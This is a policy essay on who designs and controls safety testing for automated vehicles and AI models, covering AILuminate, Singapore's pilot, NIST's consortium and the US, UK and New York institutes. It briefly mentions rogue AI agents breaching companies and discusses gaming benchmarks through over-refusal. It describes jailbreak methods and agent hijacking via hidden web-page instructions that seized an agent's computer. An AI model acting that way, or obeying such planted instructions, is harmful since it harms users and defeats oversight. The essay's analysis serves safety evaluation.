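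The Act requires ministers to publish a Statement of Safety Principles, which will guide decisions on whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. Authorised vehicles must be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", a standard much like the one in the UN rules. In June 2026 the government proposed ten principles, according to CMS's *UK government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles* (2026). The consultation closed on 9 September, and ministers expect the full system to be in place in the second half of 2027.

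The British government had paid for its own trials, but its consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (Department for Transport, 2026), still relied on an American company's research for evidence that automated vehicles can outperform people. The robotaxi company Waymo studied its own vehicles and found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver. That is nearly 25,000 times the distance GATEway's pods covered. The department noted that the research was peer reviewed, but that the findings came from one operator and might not apply to others or to Britain.

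### Who answered the call for evidence

Before drafting the principles, the department asked for evidence and received 80 responses, 65 of them from organisations. Its summary of the responses, also titled *Automated vehicles* (Department for Transport, 2026), breaks the organisations down by type.

| Type of organisation | Responses |
|---|---|
| Safety and road user groups | 11 |
| Research, consultancy and professional bodies | 10 |
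| Insurers | 9 |
| Vehicle developers and manufacturers | 7 |
| Trade bodies | 7 |
| Legal organisations | 5 |
| Vehicle operators | 4 |
| Local government | 4 |
| Police and emergency services | 2 |
| Other public bodies and highway authorities | 3 |
| Other | 3 |
| Academia | 0 |
| Disability groups | 0 |

No university responded as an institution, which is striking because universities had been members of the publicly funded consortia. Some academics may still have responded, either among the 15 individuals or through a research body, and other respondents recommended 11 university researchers by name. The department could have approached universities directly, as it did the public when it commissioned six workshops on the safety standard.

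Developers, operators and trade bodies together sent 18 responses, or 28% of those from organisations, but they agreed on several points that would limit outside scrutiny. Several industry respondents thought comparisons with human drivers were unnecessary because the UN rules would ensure safety, and pointed to the manufacturer's own safety case as a source of evidence. Some critics objected that the government's approach already relied too heavily on such safety cases, and contrasted it with the way regulators license drivers and medicines.

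The department has taken one step towards independent testing. Two of its agencies, including the one that runs the driving test, have adapted the criteria that examiners use for human learners and intend to apply them first to vehicles in commercial pilots.

### Passenger services in 2026

On 3 September 2026 Uber and the British company Wayve began carrying paying passengers in London in cars driven by Wayve's software. Nordqvist (2026), in *Uber and Wayve begin supervised autonomous rides in London*, reports that the city's transport authority had approved up to 15 vehicles for a one-year trial. A licensed driver sits behind the wheel and remains legally responsible.

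The companies could have sought a new kind of permit, available since 15 May, that allows passenger trials without a safety driver. As of 4 September, nobody had completed the first stage of that process in London, according to *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026). Eight years after GATEway, London's passengers still rode with someone ready to take over, though now at ordinary traffic speeds.

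### China's nine consortia

In November 2023, the Chinese ministries responsible for industry, policing, housing and transport invited carmakers to apply for a national pilot. Each carmaker had to form a consortium with the organisation that would operate its vehicles, and apply through the provincial industry department. The pilot covers Level 3 vehicles, which drive themselves in some conditions but may ask a person to take over, and Level 4 vehicles, which need no such help within set limits.

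The ministries announced nine consortia on 4 June 2024. Their members included the carmakers BYD, Nio, Changan and FAW, a truck maker and a bus maker. According to a brokerage note by 崔 and 完颜 (2024), *试点联合体出炉 智能网联再加速*, the ministries relied on expert opinion and considered the type of vehicle, the city, the automated functions and the company's previous testing. Companies' own tests therefore helped them get selected. Choosing well-prepared companies is sensible for safety, but it will probably make the pilot's results look better than the whole industry's would.

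The pilot has five stages:

1. application and selection
2. approval of the product
3. use on the road
4. suspension and withdrawal, where necessary
5. evaluation and adjustment

Selection was only the first step. Dou (2024) reported in *China Approves First Batch of Advanced Autonomous Driving Licenses* that the nine companies had won the right to drive in seven cities. But according to Wallstreetcn's *MIIT* (2024), the industry ministry had cautioned that selection was neither product approval nor permission to use the roads.

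Local authorities decide where the vehicles may go. Chongqing's economic commission, police and city management bureau designated ten stretches of city road, totalling 36.57 km, and seven stretches of expressway, totalling 88.94 km (重庆市经济和信息化委员会, 2024, *关于指定开放智能网联汽车准入和上路通行试点路段的通告*). A pass under such limits is easier to interpret than GATEway's results because it applies to a particular vehicle and place.

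The Chinese authorities can refuse a vehicle, which no reviewer of GATEway's final report could do. But the state also wants some of the companies it regulates to succeed, because several of the carmakers, including FAW and SAIC, are state-owned.

### What a company loses by reporting a failure

A member of a British consortium had no approval to lose, so it could admit a failure without risking a ban, but it had little to gain from doing so. GATEway was partly meant to help its technology suppliers improve their commercial offering, and a published list of takeovers could have put off their customers. The project also had a steering committee to deal with any incident that threatened its reputation. TRL deserves credit for publishing the incidents and the passengers' complaints, but the government was paying between half and 70% of each project's planned costs and could have required the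 consortia to publish takeovers and vehicle logs as a condition of the grants.

In China, a company has a strong incentive to find faults before the product assessment, because failing it could keep the vehicle off the road. Once the vehicle is approved, reporting a fault could lead to suspension, so the company may prefer to fix it quietly or describe it as minor. The operator may also notice the fault, but the operator belongs to the same consortium and would lose the use of the vehicle too. The authorities therefore need records that neither the company nor the operator can edit.

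British companies will face similar pressure once they hold authorisations under the 2024 Act. In the call for evidence, several respondents wanted companies to report every incident, including near misses, partly because they feared that companies would deliberately leave out minor ones. Industry respondents replied that near misses were neither a useful nor a practical measure of safety. The objection has some merit, since nobody has comparable figures for human drivers and the government has yet to define a near miss. But a regulator could still see that one company's near misses had doubled after a software update, even without figures for human drivers.

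Many respondents also supported no-blame investigations, which aim to learn from an incident instead of punishing someone. They would make it safer for a company to be honest, provided that the investigators are separate from the officials who can withdraw its authorisation.

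## AI safety tests designed by industry bodies

AILuminate, a test of how often chatbots give harmful answers, is the closest counterpart in AI to the trials above. MLCommons, a consortium of technology companies and researchers, released it in December 2024. Employees of several companies whose models it grades helped write it. Singapore and the United States have instead brought industry together under a government body. Singapore did this to try out tests on AI products already in use, and the United States did it to develop measurement methods.

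### Who pays for AILuminate and who writes it

MLCommons grew out of a project that measured how fast computers run AI software. It is a non-profit of the kind that American tax law reserves for trade associations and similar business groups. Before an increase due in June 2025, a large company paid a $90,000 joining fee and $90,000 a year for membership with voting rights, according to MLCommons' *Get Involved*. MLCommons' *Our Members* explains that academics, individuals and small startups can join for free. The safety tests "would not be possible" without sponsors, according to MLCommons' *A collaborative, transparent approach to safer AI*.

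A working group that anyone can join made design decisions, such as which hazards to cover, by consensus. Its contributors include people from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, universities and research groups such as RAND. *AILuminate* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. Ghosh works at NVIDIA, and one of the three chairs, MLCommons' president Peter Mattson, works at Google. The developers' own staff helped to write this method, whereas in Australia the providers' trade association had a seat on the project board.

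In its FAQ, *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, MLCommons responds to the conflict of interest by saying that its directors have a legal duty to the organisation, the process is open and outside firms wrote the test questions. It also sees "little to no long-term incentive" to cheat. An open process does make it hard for one company to tilt the test towards its own model, but it is weaker protection against choices that suit all the developers, such as a lenient pass mark. And a company about to launch a chatbot has an obvious short-term incentive to cheat, which is presumably why MLCommons threatens offenders with a permanent ban.

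### How a chatbot gets its grade

AILuminate covers 12 hazards, ranging from violent crime, child sexual exploitation and weapons of mass destruction to defamation and giving medical or legal advice without a disclaimer. Three outside suppliers wrote 24,000 English prompts, the messages that testers send to a chatbot. Half are for practice and half are for the official test, with 1,000 prompts per hazard in each half. MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret so that developers cannot train their models on them. Some prompts imitate users who ask outright for something harmful, and others imitate users who offer an excuse, such as being a safety researcher.

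Several AI models then evaluate each answer. MLCommons trained some of them on answers labelled by three human raters each. It does not disclose which models it uses or how it combines their ratings, because a developer with copies of the models could use them to filter out every answer they would mark as a violation.

The grade depends on how the chatbot's share of violating answers compares with a reference score. As the reference, MLCommons uses the worse score of the two best-scoring small models that anyone can download. The table combines the grading rules with the English results in MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model*.

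| Grade | Violating answers | Systems with this grade |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | No more than 0.1% of all answers | None |
| Very Good | Up to 0.5 times the reference | Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemma 2 9b, Phi 3.5 MoE |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, two Llama 3.1 models, Phi 3.5 Mini, Mistral Large and Ministral 8B with moderation |
| Fair | 1.5 to 3 times the reference | Mistral Large, Ministral 8B |
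| Poor | 3 times the reference or more | OLMo 7b |

If the two best small models give violating answers to 1.5% and 2% of the official prompts, the reference is 2%. A chatbot that gives 420 violating answers to the 12,000 prompts scores 3.5%, which is 1.75 times the reference, so its grade is Fair. It would need fewer than 360 violating answers to be graded Good and no more than 12 to be graded Excellent.

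A chatbot graded Good is therefore about as safe as the best small open models. MLCommons calls this the "minimum acceptable level of safety", but the comparison cannot show that this level is acceptable. Even if every model on the market were dangerous, at least two would still be graded Good. The carmakers' reference driver was flawed, but they at least compared vehicles with something other than the industry's own products.

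The overall grade also counts every violation equally, so instructions for making nerve gas count the same as tax advice without a disclaimer. MLCommons publishes a separate grade for each hazard, which largely solves the problem for a careful reader, but its rules allow a company to advertise the overall grade alone.

### Errors by the AI judges

Ghosh and colleagues believe that the judges are the largest source of error. They tuned the judges to miss as few violations as possible, so the judges wrongly flag many harmless answers. They argue that this has little effect on the grades because the same bias affects the reference models' results.

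The bias does not cancel out, though. Suppose a chatbot's true violation rate is 2% and the reference's is 1%, which should earn a Fair. If the judges also flag 1.5% of harmless answers, the measured rates become about 3.5% and 2.5%. The ratio falls from 2 to 1.4, and the chatbot gets a Good. The same error makes a very safe chatbot look less safe than it is. If judges wrongly flag more than one harmless answer in a thousand, even a perfect system could not earn an Excellent.

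Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge that a result's margin of error can span more than one grade, which matters most to a buyer choosing between a system graded Good and one graded Fair.

### Which results the public can see

Commercial products can fail MLCommons' test publicly and by name. Mistral's two systems were graded Fair, which is below MLCommons' minimum, though both rose to Good when a filter was applied to their answers. The only Poor grade went to a non-profit's older model, which MLCommons had included to show how difficult the test was.

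But a developer can keep its product out of the table. Alongside its French results, MLCommons lists three systems that qualified for inclusion but whose makers prohibited testing or asked it to omit the results: xAI's Grok 3, Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS and a Nemotron model from NVIDIA, Ghosh's employer. Naming them is much better than leaving them out silently, but the list does not show which companies refused testing and which asked MLCommons to withhold results. If the companies that expect bad grades are the most likely to opt out, the table will make the industry look safer than it is.

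Developers now get more warning as well. At the launch, they had not seen the prompts or the judges in advance, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Launches LLM Safety Benchmark* (2024). A few months later, MLCommons announced that it would give them notice and a practice test. One version of the practice test uses the same secret judges as the official one, so a company can test, adjust its chatbot and test again before it receives a public grade. These adjustments may well make the chatbot safer, but they may only improve its AILuminate results.

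Even the official prompts are not entirely secret. When MLCommons tests a chatbot that runs on its developer's computers, the developer receives every prompt and could record it. MLCommons forbids recording the prompts and keeps reserve prompts that it can use to look for signs of cheating.

Outsiders can run an approximate version of the test with free software, a tenth of the practice prompts and a publicly available judge. They cannot repeat the official test, and MLCommons' *AILuminate Messaging Guidelines* "strictly" prohibit publishing any unofficial result. There is good reason to keep the official prompts secret, but the ban on publication is harder to defend because it would stop a researcher from reporting that a chatbot with a good official grade did badly on the practice prompts.

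*What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends that evaluators disclose their method, the limits of their results and any potential conflicts of interest. MLCommons publishes the test's limits beside the grades, but readers have to go to other pages to learn which of the graded companies helped write the test.

### One message at a time

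AILuminate judges one answer to one message, but a real user who gets a refusal can try again. Cisco (2026) argues that such tests, including AILuminate, systematically understate the risk from repeated attempts. Cisco sells security products for AI, so it has an interest in finding such gaps, but a study that MLCommons itself commissioned supports the criticism. In that study, the testing firm PRISM Eval used software to rewrite prompts after each failure, which raised their success rate from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

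MLCommons has since developed a second test, for jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safeguards. All 39 models it tried did worse on this test than on the ordinary safety test. MLCommons published these results without naming the models, as it did with a trial version of AILuminate in Chinese. It says it withholds names while a test is in development, which is reasonable because, as it acknowledges, the jailbreak test's judges still make too many errors for high-stakes decisions. MLCommons planned a full release for early 2026, but in June its website still described the jailbreak test as a draft, so buyers can currently see named results only for the ordinary safety test.

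The test also counts violations but not needless refusals. A chatbot that refused every request would commit no violations and, if the judges made no mistakes, would be graded Excellent, just as an age check that refused everybody would admit no children. MLCommons considers such a chatbot unlikely, but a developer could quite plausibly improve a chatbot's grade by making it refuse harmless questions about medicine or crime.

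Grades also go out of date quickly, because MLCommons treats any change to a chatbot as a new system. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey of the field, still reported grades for Claude 3.5 and other models from 2024. It lists Mistral Large with a filter as Very Good, but MLCommons' first English table listed it as Good. If both grades are for the same version, the grade improved without any change to the product, perhaps because MLCommons had updated the judges or the reference.

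### The case for an industry-built test

MLCommons reasonably argues that formal standards take years and set broad aims, whereas AI needs precise, continually updated measures. A consortium can also pay for more prompts and human raters than a university group could, and continue the work after the first paper. Companies that share one test save the cost of developing their own, and buyers can compare the results.

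MLCommons often compares its work to crash-test ratings for cars, noting that five-star cars' share of sales in one large market rose from almost nothing to more than 86%. This is good evidence for publishing ratings, but not for letting industry write the test, because the American government's road safety agency started the original ratings programme.

No government appears to require an AILuminate grade, and MLCommons acknowledges that the main American guidance on AI risk, from the standards institute NIST, does not mention the test. AILuminate may instead gain influence through international standards, since MLCommons helps write the ISO/IEC series on AI testing. Japan's carmakers also worked through ISO while their driver model was becoming part of a UN regulation.

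In February 2026 MLCommons (2026) announced an assurance programme backed by KPMG, Google, Microsoft and Qualcomm. It will offer developers practice and official tests as a service and turn the results into a risk label for company buyers and other non-specialists. Google and Microsoft both make models that AILuminate has graded. If developers pay for the service, MLCommons will need the companies it tests as customers, which was also a problem for ACCS in Australia.

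### Singapore's assurance pilot

The AI Verify Foundation, which helped to develop AILuminate, is a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency for digital industries and media. In February 2025 the foundation and IMDA launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot, described in the foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. The pilot paired organisations already using generative AI with specialist testing firms, which tested each organisation's whole application, not just the underlying model it had bought from a developer.

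Tailored tests fill a gap left by AILuminate. A hospital that uses a chatbot to summarise patients' records cares more about invented diagnoses than about whether the model will explain how to rob a bank. According to TechNode Global, participants found it difficult to narrow the risks and tests to each situation, and the organisers recommended involving subject experts throughout. A drawback of tailoring is that results from different tests cannot be used to rank the applications or the testing firms.

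More than 33 companies took part, and on 29 May 2025 the organisers published a main report and 17 case studies. AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot* lists its aims as material for future standards, the foundations of a "viable assurance market" and ideas for testing tools. The pilot was not designed to pass or fail participants, so organisations that volunteered their own products had little reason to fear public failure, which probably made recruitment easier. An outsider would struggle to repeat the tests, since many business applications are open only to a company's staff or customers.

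The second aim gave the testing firms a stake in the conclusions, because a finding that outside tests are valuable helps them sell more tests. They may be right that the tests are valuable, but the pilot is better evidence of how to test an application than of whether companies should have to pay for testing.

The pilot did influence Singapore's guidance. AI Verify Foundation's *What’s next?* sets out plans to consult on IMDA's Starter Kit, a set of voluntary guidelines for testing applications. The first version covered four risks:

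- false statements that the AI presents as fact
- undesirable content
- disclosure of data
- vulnerability to deliberate attacks

The foundation also planned to build the pilot's findings and the kit into its free testing software. By 2026 its website offered the kit and case studies from a "sandbox" that followed the pilot. The government therefore uses what it learned as advice, and companies do not need a good test result to sell their products.

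IMDA has also begun working with industry to build tests that compare models directly. On 12 November 2026, IMDA and Scale AI, an American company that supplies data and tests to AI developers, released 1,860 legal scenarios under Singapore law. They had used the scenarios to evaluate 19 models (Sehwag, 2026, *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark*). Working with such a company gets a government tests suited to its own laws sooner, but the company also wants AI developers' business.

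### The American consortium

NIST, which runs the public tests of facial age estimation, announced its AI Safety Institute Consortium in November 2023, and more than 280 organisations joined. NIST (2024) listed the first members the following February. They included Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and MLCommons, as well as banks, universities, small testing organisations such as Apollo Research and, provisionally, a trade union institute. They represented a far wider range of interests than the committee behind Japan's driving framework, whose members all worked for vehicle manufacturers.

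Each member signs a research agreement with NIST that names every person who will take part. Members contribute expertise, products, data or models, and NIST decides what the consortium works on. The consortium's original purpose was to develop scientifically grounded guidelines and standards for AI safety. It works on methods and does not grade products, so it produces no pass or fail results for named models that outsiders could try to reproduce. Separate government institutes test models before release.

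On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed its AI safety consortium the NIST AI Consortium, dropping the word "safety", as reported in MLex's *US NIST renames AI consortium and seeks new members* (2026). Some of the earlier work continues, but the focus is now on measurement, innovation and adoption. The new aims include promoting American AI technology, according to ANSI's *NIST Expands and Renames Its AI Consortium, Invites New Members* (2026). One of the consortium's six task groups is working on a "zero draft" about testing and evaluation, an early text for formal standards bodies to build on. Another works on how people label data about AI risks.

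Whatever the consortium is called, better measurement methods could help people who care about safety as much as those who want faster adoption. But its new aims remove a check. When a government wants a technology to be safe and companies want to sell it, each has some reason to question the other's evidence. When both want the technology to spread, the consortium has to rely on its other members to question the evidence. MeriTalk reported that existing participants must sign an amendment accepting the new scope, so those members had little say over the change.

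## Government AI institutes and the companies they test

The United States and Britain each have a public body that tests advanced AI models, often before their release. The American one, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until autumn 2026. It is part of NIST, which also runs the industry consortium on measurement. The British one is the AI Security Institute. Taxpayers fund both, so unlike ACCS in Australia, neither needs the companies it tests as customers. But both need a company's consent to test its unreleased models.

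### How a pre-deployment evaluation works

An evaluation begins with an agreement. In August 2024 the American body, then called the AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release, and it planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies. NIST has described such agreements only in outline, so outsiders cannot tell whether a company may limit the tests or delay a report.

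The company then provides a version of the model. The version that the public will use has safeguards, such as training to refuse dangerous requests and filters that block harmful answers. Testing it shows how well the safeguards work. To find out what the model could do for someone who got past them, evaluators need a version without them. If the protected version fails to explain how to make a pathogen more infectious, evaluators who have only that version may not know whether the model lacks the knowledge or the safeguards stopped it from answering. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers "frequently" provide models with reduced or removed safeguards, which implies that they sometimes don't.

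The length of access matters too. Suppose a model completes a certain hacking task in one attempt out of 20. A criminal can keep trying for months after the release, but an evaluator with time for only ten attempts has a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of never seeing the model succeed. The evaluator would need 59 attempts to bring that chance below 5%.

The institutes' tests differ from AILuminate, which sends every chatbot the same kind of single messages. When the American and British institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, they examined its knowledge of biology, its hacking and programming skills and the strength of its safeguards. They compared it with earlier models, which shows whether a new model is more capable but not whether it is too dangerous to release. NIST can also call on specialists from other agencies and run tests in classified settings,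 which a private evaluator would struggle to do.

Finally, the evaluators give the company their findings. The two institutes published a joint report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet four weeks after Anthropic released it. More often, the developer publishes a short summary in its system card, a document about a new model's abilities and risks. The developer chooses which of the government's findings to mention.

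### The American agreements

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2024 | The AI Safety Institute signs agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic |
| November and December 2024 | The American and British institutes publish joint reports on a model from each company |
| June 2025 | The Trump administration renames the American institute CAISI |
| May 2026 | CAISI announces agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
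| August 2026 | The White House finalises a voluntary testing framework; Congress begins asking why CAISI has stopped publishing reports |
| October 2026 | News reports call the centre CAISSI and describe plans to move senior officials to the White House |

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. That is about two a month since the first agreements, a substantial output for a small organisation. But the total doesn't show how long the evaluators had with each model, how often they got a version without safeguards or how many serious problems they found. The centre has published full reports on only a small fraction of these evaluations.

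CAISI had also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. MeriTalk said the changes were meant to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, while NIST cited directives from the commerce secretary and the government's AI Action Plan. Neither said which terms had changed. The changes would matter a great deal if, for example, they gave CAISI less time with each model or let a company veto publication.

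NIST calls CAISI the industry's "primary point of contact" in the government for testing and research. A single contact saves companies from dealing with several agencies that each want to run the same test. However, CAISI couldn't do much of its work without the cooperation of five companies, so it has a reason to avoid embarrassing them even though they don't pay its staff.

### White House oversight and the halt in reports

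In November 2026 the Associated Press reported that White House officials had become more involved in the centre's work. Its story, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), cites two anonymous former officials who said CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information about a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology policy chief, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months before that, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had reportedly invited both men to help manage the centre.

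Critics told the Associated Press that they feared officials might alter or mute findings to please the technology industry, though the story gives no example of this happening. Others argued that a closer connection to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. It needs the money, since it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. If each employee cost $200,000 in salary and overheads, that would pay for 50 people and leave nothing for computing. Such work could require hundreds of people, according to *Public vs Private Bodies*.

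The centre has also lacked stable leadership. The government hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director. These changes may have disrupted the centre's work as much as any interference from the White House.

The halt in published reports is more worrying because publication is the main protection against interference. If the centre regularly published its results and methods, companies and outside researchers could notice when a conclusion did not follow from the evidence. Without reports, the public has to trust that nobody interfered. ABC News reported that the White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

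Some of the pressure to strengthen the centre has come from OpenAI, a company it tests, which asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. OpenAI may sincerely want better tests, but a large developer could also prefer one federal evaluator to separate demands from many states.

### The undisclosed testing framework

In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government early access to powerful models, which *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (CBS News, 2026) describes as previews before public release. The White House announced on 3 August that the framework was final. But it did not publish the document, the testing metrics or the date when companies would start using it (Wang, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*, 2026). It also would not disclose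 who had seen the text, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

According to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026), the framework covers the hacking abilities of advanced American models, and the White House completed it weeks after rogue AI agents breached companies. It will exempt lower-cost "open" models, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). This detail emerged after the White House met leading technology companies, so those companies may know much more about the framework than the public does.

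The exemption could make sense if cheap open models are much less capable than the best ones. It would spare small developers and let a tiny testing staff concentrate on the models that matter most. But price is an imperfect guide to danger, and a mistake about an open model is harder to correct than one about a model that runs only on its developer's computers, because the developer cannot take back copies that people have downloaded.

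The government has good reasons to keep some of the framework secret. Published hacking tasks could help attackers, and companies could train their models to pass them. MLCommons hides its official prompts to prevent such training. But the government could publish who runs the tests, what counts as a bad result and what happens after one. Britain's NPL published the thresholds and error rates of the police software it tested, and the public could use them to question the police's claims. The framework was still secret in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

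Later that month, President Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a separate voluntary safety pact. According to TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026), he also officially renamed AI "Super Intelligence" at the event, which explains the testing centre's latest name. As of November, the administration had not said how it would monitor whether companies kept to the pact.

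### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain announced its institute in November 2023, at a summit where leading AI companies agreed that governments could test their models before release. According to its website in 2025, the institute had £66 million a year in funding and more than 100 technical staff. It therefore has far more capacity than the American centre, even though many of the largest AI developers are based in the United States.

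Companies have sometimes given UK AISI deep access. OpenAI says in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) that it gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards, internal guidance, and versions of its models without safeguards. Evaluators could turn individual safeguards on and off to find out which one had failed. This is far more access than most outside evaluators get, but OpenAI gave it voluntarily and could provide less next time.

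The institute has said that it is not a regulator, does not certify models as safe and considers developers responsible for the safety of their products. This is more careful than a general claim that a technology works, and it makes it harder for a company to advertise a government test as an endorsement.

Its publications are less useful to someone who wants to compare companies. In May 2024 it published test results for five models, identified only by colour, and found that all five were highly vulnerable to basic jailbreaks. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) combined evidence from more than 30 models to describe how the technology was changing. Anonymity probably makes companies more willing to cooperate, and general trends can be enough for a minister planning a law. But a hospital choosing between two chatbots can't learn from these reports which has the weaker safeguards.

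In October 2026 the institute published technical guidance on gaps that appear while developers train and evaluate advanced models, according to *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* (Daws, 2026). Such guidance could have a wide effect, because developers run many tests during training that no outside evaluator sees, but the institute cannot compel them to follow it.

### New York's own testing centre

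On 10 November 2026, New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, launched a state-backed centre to test advanced AI models independently. "The stakes are too high to simply take AI companies at their word," she said. The New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research is based at Binghamton University, but its more than 80 scientists will stay at their own institutions around the state. Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech and Jeannette Wing of Columbia University are its interim directors, according to Fingerlakes1.com's *New York launches AI safety research center at Binghamton University* (2026).

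The centre will test models and develop measurements and standards. *AI testing facility to be opened in NYS, Gov. Hochul says* (Spangler, 2026) also lists research on how AI systems work and training for safety experts. SUNY, the state university system, says the goal is to create the nation's only public academic centre for fundamental research on AI safety, security and transparency.

Donors led by Tom Secunda, a co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg, gave the centre $30 million, and SUNY and the state contributed an initial $25 million for research. Secunda also chairs the board of Empire AI, the $500 million public-private partnership whose computers the centre will use. These roles do not make him a seller of the models being tested, but a public register of interests would help, especially as university researchers often receive grants from technology companies.

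The centre has not announced any power to demand an unreleased model. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks explaining how they manage serious risks and to report critical incidents within 72 hours. Hochul's office hopes that the centre's researchers will scrutinise the frameworks, according to a Politico report quoted in Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026). The researchers don't need permission to do that or to test models already on sale. But to test models before release, New York will probably need agreements like the federal ones, and a company that already works with CAISSI may see little reason to sign another.

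### Who holds which role

| | CAISSI | AI Security Institute | New York centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The federal government | The British government | Private donors, SUNY and the state |
| Who writes the method | The centre's staff; the authors of the White House framework are undisclosed | The institute's staff | University researchers |
| Who supplies unreleased models | Companies, by agreement | Companies, by agreement | No arrangement announced |
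| Who runs the test | The centre, with help from other agencies | The institute | University researchers |
| Who controls the report | The centre, now under closer White House supervision | The institute, which often withholds models' names | No rules announced |
| Who acts on the result | Mainly the company | Mainly the company | The company; state officials enforce reporting duties |

All three institutes are better placed than ACCS was to report that a technology does not work, because they would still have work afterwards. Public employees also control the test method, whereas carmakers largely controlled it in the automated driving tests. The main weakness is that the institutes rely on the companies to supply unreleased models.

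Government institutes do not need a company's consent to test a model that anyone can download, or to publish the results. In 2025, the American centre published a long evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that, when testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. The centre has seldom published such specific figures about named, unreleased American models.

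The DeepSeek evaluation also shows that a government can have its own interest in test results. Lutnick used it to declare that American AI "dominates", and his department had already tasked the centre with protecting American companies from burdensome foreign rules. The measured gap is large and the testers may have been fair, but a minister who wants American models to win has a stake in which comparisons the centre makes and publishes.

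Governments buy AI as well. MeriTalk noted that the new testing agreements came soon after Pentagon deals with major technology firms. In February 2025, the British government renamed its testing body, the AI Safety Institute, the AI Security Institute, and on the same day signed an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. A buyer has a good reason to want honest tests, since it will suffer from a product's faults. But once it has publicly committed to the product, it also has a reason to keep bad results quiet, as the Home Office did for a time with police facial recognition.

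### Faults that developers fixed

The best reply to these doubts is that the institutes have found real faults and companies have fixed them. NIST says its agreements support "voluntary product improvements", and the companies have given examples.

According to OpenAI's 2025 account, CAISI's engineers found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that can browse websites and carry out tasks for its user. The engineers first thought that OpenAI's other defences made the flaws useless to an attacker. They then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker gets an AI agent to follow malicious instructions, for example by hiding them in a web page. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of receiving CAISI's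 report.

The British institute concentrated on safeguards meant to keep OpenAI's systems from helping with biological weapons. It sent the company more than a dozen reports of weaknesses, and OpenAI responded with technical fixes and changes to how it enforced its rules. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that government testers found a universal jailbreak, a method that gets past safeguards on many different requests, and that Anthropic redesigned part of its protection instead of just blocking that one method.

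These examples come from the companies, which are more likely to publicise a fault they fixed than one they left alone. The examples are still persuasive because their technical details are specific and unflattering. They also show an advantage of cooperation, since a regulator with a court order might have received the model but not the engineers' help in understanding it.

Some evidence suggests that safeguards have improved overall. In its trends report, the British institute found that its experts needed several hours to find a universal jailbreak in a newer generation of models, up from minutes in an earlier one, a roughly 40-fold increase. But its experts still found one in every system they tested. A few hours of expert work is a real obstacle for a casual user but a minor one for a well-funded group.

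### What a bad result can lead to

A bad result from either national institute does not by itself prevent a company from releasing a model. In the 2024 tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the American evaluators found that publicly known jailbreaks routinely bypassed its safeguards. The report appeared after the release, and the model stayed on the market. Anthropic could reasonably have pointed out that competitors' models had the same weakness, but if that justified a release, every company could release a vulnerable model as long as the others did.

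The American government can still stop a model by other means. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department, of which NIST is part, used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) calls this arrangement a licensing system in practice, although the June executive order disclaims any licensing requirement.

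This makes the American system less voluntary. A company that knows the government can block its product has a strong reason to agree to a test. It also has a reason to be less candid during the test, because a fault it helps evaluators find could now cost it weeks of sales. British ministers have not used their institute's results in this way, which may help explain why companies have shared so much with it.

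The American approach is harder to defend because its standard is unpublished. Companies can't prepare to meet a standard they haven't seen, and the public can't tell whether officials withdrew a model because it was dangerous, or whether they restored one because its maker lobbied well.

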